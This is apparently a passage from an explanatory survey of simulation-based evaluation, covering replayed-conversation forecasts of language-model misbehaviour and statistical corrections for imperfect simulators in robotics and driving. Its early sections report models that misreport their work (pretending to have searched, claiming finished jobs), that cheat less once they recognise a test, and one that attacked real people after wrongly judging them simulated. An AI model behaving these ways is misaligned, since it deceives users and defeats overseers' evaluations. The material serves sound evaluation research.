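| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays predicted the first two changes almost exactly, but did worse than the no-change forecast on the other two. They were closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds. The registered test averaged a score that penalises a forecast for giving the observed count a low probability. The replays' average was slightly worse than the no-change forecast's, so the study did not support the main hypothesis that replaying conversations beats assuming no change.

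Williams and colleagues point out that the replays beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the replays, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows before the release which cases they will be. The replays won only three of the other nine cases. A developer could still use them as a warning that something may be about to change, provided someone then checks whether the change is real.

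The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model opens its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about 3. The method did better with the same fault on an earlier model, GPT-5.1. An automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour in simulated replies from that model found calculator hacking, which was new at the time, so the search would have revealed the problem before release.

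### Where the forecast errors come from

The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The set-up in which the new model writes its replies may differ from the real product, for example in how its tools respond. And the users of the new model may write different prompts from the users of the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues made another set of replays after the release, using GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The error then splits into two factors:

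forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in replays of the new conversations) × (rate in replays of the new conversations / real rate)

Only the prompts differ in the first factor, and only the environment differs in the second. This is the earlier split between a candidate's error and the simulator's own error, with ratios instead of differences, and the two parts can again cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging, since a company can improve its own test environment but can't know what future users will ask.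 Measuring how much of the error comes from the environment requires conversations with the released model, so it can't be done when the forecast is made.

The prompts can still make a forecast inaccurate. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so a forecast based on the most recent conversations may be better than one based on many months. Both would miss a change in how people use the product, such as one caused by a new tool.

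Replays can also miss rare events. If a fault occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so developers need tests that deliberately look for such cases.

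### Replays by outsiders and replays with tools

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's conversations with users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions were accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones. But for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model works with tools, such as claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where these faults occur.

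Tool use is hard to simulate even with private data. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of the network services.

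To check the simulation's realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the model mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result shows that one particular model can't tell the two apart, and the researchers had used that comparison to adjust the simulation over eight rounds. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

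### When a model recognises the test

All these forecasts assume that an agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A falling ball can't know that it is in a simulator, but a language model sometimes can. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks that it takes to be real and on 1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test tasks, the test finds a cheating rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

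If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its cheating rate in use is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

The test understates the problem by a factor of five. A tester needs to know how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes, because recognition does no harm if the model behaves the same way.

To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether complete conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of the conversations from standard test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replays contain few such clues because real users wrote the prompts, and this may be replay's clearest advantage over invented scenarios.

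There is less evidence on how much agents change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% for its successor, Fable 5.2. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test would be weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

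Companies more often publish figures on how often models recognize tests than on how this recognition affects their behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

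A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation at the UK AI Security Institute and reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that it believes nothing is real.

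## Correcting simulated scores with real measurements

Simulated rooms, simulated customers and replayed conversations all give scores that differ from the real ones by an unknown amount. A tester who can afford a few real trials can estimate that amount and correct for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to do this, extending formulas that survey statisticians had long used. They wrote it for predictions from machine-learning models, but a simulated trial is also a prediction of how the real one will go. The method has four steps:

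1. Run a few cases both in reality and in the simulator.
2. Calculate the average difference, real minus simulated, over these pairs.
3. Run many further cases in the simulator only.
4. Add the difference to the average of the further simulations.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 40 real trials. In simulated copies of the same 40 trials it succeeds 70% of the time, and in 1,000 further simulations 68% of the time. The corrected estimate is

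0.68 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.58

or 58%. The simulator overstates success by about 10 points, so the tester takes 10 points off its score. The same sum also works as a small adjustment to the real result. The 40 cases seem to have been slightly easier than usual, since the simulator scored 70% on them and 68% in general, so the tester lowers the real score by 2 points.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. If the simulator's long-run success rate is s and the real rate is r, the further simulations average s and the paired differences average r − s, so their sum averages r. In the earlier example with 102, 100 and 95, the paired trials would estimate the difference of 5 between 100 and 95, which no amount of simulation could reveal.

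### When the correction helps

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. The pairs and the further simulations are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N

where R and S are the real and simulated scores, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of further simulations. If R and S both have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then

Var(R − S) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

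The mean of n real trials alone has a variance of σ²/n. With enough further simulations that their sampling variance is negligible, the correction lowers this variance only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so ρ must exceed ½. Below that, subtracting the simulated scores adds more noise than it removes. With 40 pairs and 1,000 further simulations, the threshold is ½ + 40/2,000, or 0.52.

The three percentages in the example don't determine the correlation, because the same totals can come from very different pairs:

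| Outcome of the 40 pairs | Close agreement | Weak agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 23 | 18 |
| Success only in reality | 1 | 6 |
| Success only in simulation | 5 | 10 |
| Failure in both | 11 | 6 |
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Corrected estimate | 58% | 58% |
| 95% interval | 46% to 70% | 38% to 78% |

The 40 real trials alone give an interval from 45% to 75%. If the simulated and real results agree closely, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from 65 real trials. If they agree only weakly, it is as precise as one from 24, and the tester would have done better to ignore the simulator. Running more simulations wouldn't fix this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. Even with close agreement, an unlimited number of simulations would narrow the interval only from 12.0 points either side to 11.6.

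Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on data sets with complete labels, hiding most of the labels so they could check the results. In one test, they asked whether certain chemical modifications are more common in the disordered parts of proteins. They needed 316 true labels to establish this with AlphaFold's predictions and 799 without them. The gain was smaller in a study of income and health insurance, which needed 5,569 labels with predictions and 6,653 without. When they treated the predictions as real measurements, the resulting intervals missed the true value in every application.

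### Control variates

The correction above counts the simulator's evidence in full, even when it is poor. The method of *control variates* multiplies it by a weight β:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average on the pairs − simulated average on the further cases)

A weight of 1 gives the estimate of 58%, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With many further simulations, the variance is (σ_R² − 2βρσ_Rσ_S + β²σ_S²)/n, where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. It is smallest at β = ρσ_R/σ_S, where it equals

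(1 − ρ²) × σ_R²/n

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that any weight between zero and twice the best weight reduces the variance. When the two variances are equal, the best weight is ρ, so a weight of 1 reduces the variance only if ρ is more than one half.

This table gives the variance relative to real trials alone, for equal variances and many simulations:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
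|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, 2(1 − ρ) | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Best weight, 1 − ρ² | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The weight matters most when the simulator is poor. In the example with weak agreement, the best weight is 0.14, and the estimate is 59.7% with an interval from 45% to 75%, the same as without a simulator. With close agreement, the weight is 0.71, and the interval is only slightly narrower than before. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) add a similar weight to prediction-powered inference in *PPI++* and find that the result is essentially never worse than using the real data alone.

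That guarantee applies to large samples. The tester has to estimate the best weight and the remaining variance from the pairs, and with few pairs the variance estimate can easily be too small. Planning a study also requires a guess at the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of real measurements required and warns that researchers who count predictions as real measurements will plan studies that are too small.

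### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their method, SureSim, produces intervals that are valid for any number of trials, without assuming a bell curve. They tested a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, and π0, a general-purpose policy. The diffusion policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single tomato, and they had fine-tuned π0 on seven objects.

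The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The further simulations used up to 2,100 models from an existing collection. Simulated and real attempts from the same starting point often end differently by chance, so for each real starting point the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. They scored partial success between 0 and 1, and repeated the analysis on 100 random samples of 60 pairs.

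| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same cases | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Average simulated score, further cases | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of the real score | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
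| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

The size of the simulator's average error has little to do with the saving. The error was about as large for the diffusion policy, where the simulator helped most, as for π0 with three starting positions, where it didn't help at all. In the second case, the researchers had left out the hardest position, and the real robot succeeded almost every time. The real scores hardly varied, so the simulator had almost nothing to predict, and subtracting its scores doubled the variance. A tester can find out from the paired scores alone whether the simulator will help, before running thousands more simulations.

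For the diffusion policy, the variances suggest a saving of more than 40%, but the actual saving was 25%. Much of the difference is probably due to using intervals that hold for any small sample. To test whether intervals without this guarantee are safe, Badithela and colleagues treated one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation, so they could calculate the true average from 400 held-out cases. Intervals from control variates contained that average less often as the number of simulations grew.

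### Sim2Val

Developers of self-driving cars can rebuild their recordings of real drives in a simulator, which gives them paired real and simulated scores with little extra work. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to 138 recorded drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated drives. For one score, the distance to the nearest other vehicle, the real and simulated values were almost perfectly correlated. Using the simulator reduced the variance of the average by 82.9%, so the 138 real drives were as informative as 807 would have been without it. Even a perfect simulator could have raised that number only to 138 + 781 = 919.

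They had much less success with a four-legged robot that follows speed commands. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between its real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. They then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. According to their formula, 145 pairs would be as good as 200 real trials. But this leaves out the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195 and reduce the saving to about five trials.

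The training data can come from other tests. In a driving experiment, Luo and colleagues trained such a model on other kinds of road situation, and it still improved the correlation without using up any pairs. *X4Val* (2026) extends the idea to unpaired data, such as real trials from an older version of the policy.

### Betting on the next trial

In 2026, researchers at Iowa State University proposed using simulators to decide how to place imaginary bets on the next real result. These bets test possible values of the robot's true success rate.

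To test whether the true success rate is 50%, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each real trial. Each trial multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − 0.5), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true rate is 50%, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore rule out 50% if the wealth reaches 20. Repeating the test for every possible rate leaves a 95% interval of rates not ruled out.

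The simulators' predictions only determine the stakes. Suppose the true rate is 80%. If the simulator also predicts 80%, the best stake is 1.2, so a success multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and a failure by 0.4. Ruling out a rate of 50% then takes about 16 trials. If the simulator predicts 55%, the stake is only 0.2 and ruling out 50% takes about 54 trials. If it predicts 40%, the tester bets on failure and loses wealth, so 50% stays in the interval. A bad simulator therefore widens the interval but doesn't make it miss the true rate more often than the stated error rate.

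Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a set of simulators and give more weight to those that predicted earlier trials well. The method needs no pairs, and the tester can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time. In tests on artificial data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. With ten trials or fewer, they were only about 10% narrower. The comparison omitted SureSim because most of these tests had no pairs.

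It is less clear how much of the gain comes from simulating the robot. The method uses only the mean and variance of each simulator's scores, and in most of the tests the "simulators" were hundreds of artificial distributions with different means and variances. For a humanoid robot following speed commands, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well overall as these much larger sets, and better in the first few trials.

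In an earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, the same group (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses the bets as weights in an average. They prove that this beats a plain average only when the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. They tested the method on a small robot arm that moves a bucket by 102 mm, for which no matching simulator existed. Most banks of artificial distributions gave a better estimate of the placement error than the plain average of up to 30 trials, but a deliberately skewed bank didn't. The method has no guarantee like the one for the intervals, and the tester has to judge from the growth of the wealth whether the bets are working.

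### Which conditions the real trials cover

All these methods assume that the real trials are a random sample of the conditions that matter. Suppose the robot in the first example will spend half its time in dim kitchens, but the tester ran all 40 pairs in bright ones. The simulator overstates success by 10 points in bright kitchens and 30 points in dim ones. If the further simulations cover both, the true success rate is 68 − 20 = 48%, but the corrected estimate is still 58%. With 400 bright pairs, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 63% and exclude the true rate.

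If the tester knows how the conditions differ, weighting can correct for the difference. Suppose 20% of the pairs come from dim kitchens, but the robot will spend 50% of its time in dim kitchens. Each dim pair then counts 2.5 times and each bright pair 0.625 times. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that this gives valid intervals, provided the outcome depends on the conditions in the same way in both samples. But weighting can't correct for conditions that never occurred in the real trials.

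Researchers rarely meet the assumption exactly. Luo and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars tend to collect interesting or dangerous situations, and that an average can hide poor reliability in particular conditions. In the SureSim study, the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. For π0 with four starting positions, the simulated score was 0.772 on that collection and 0.820 on the paired objects. The corrected score is therefore about 0.777, nearly 5 points below the real average of 0.825. Part of this gap may be chance, but the larger collection may also be harder, in which case the two sets of objects don't represent the same conditions. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models.

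### Physical devices with a known mechanism

The correction also needs a measurable real outcome. Tests of causal discovery usually lack one, because few real systems have a known causal graph. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two devices that help with this problem. The devices produce real measurements, and their physics is simple enough for the builders to know which variables affect which.

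Ruhlmann and colleagues tested their corrections for faulty simulators on a wind tunnel with a hatch and a light tunnel with polarising filters. A computer sets the fans, lamp and filters and can record millions of observations a day without supervision. Gamella and colleagues derived the tunnels' causal graphs from physics and checked them with randomised experiments. For example, they changed the lamp's brightness at random and tested whether the sensor readings changed.

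Causal discovery algorithms did poorly on parts of this apparently easy test. Two of them, GES and UT-IGSP, found the lamp's strong, nearly linear effects on the sensors and the electric current. They had trouble with the filters, whose effect on the light is nonlinear, and with some small extra lamps whose effect shows only when little other light reaches the sensors. A third algorithm, PCMCI+, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel data, although it was designed for that kind of data.

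Tests on the devices also showed that some learned predictors relied on details of the measurement. One neural network estimated the position of the hatch from a curve of air pressure. Changing a precision setting on the barometer made it fail, even though the curve changed only slightly.

The known graphs aren't quite complete. Gamella and colleagues note that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect too weak for their experiments to detect, and that outside air pressure influences all the barometers at once. They also warn that success on the devices may not carry over to more complex systems.
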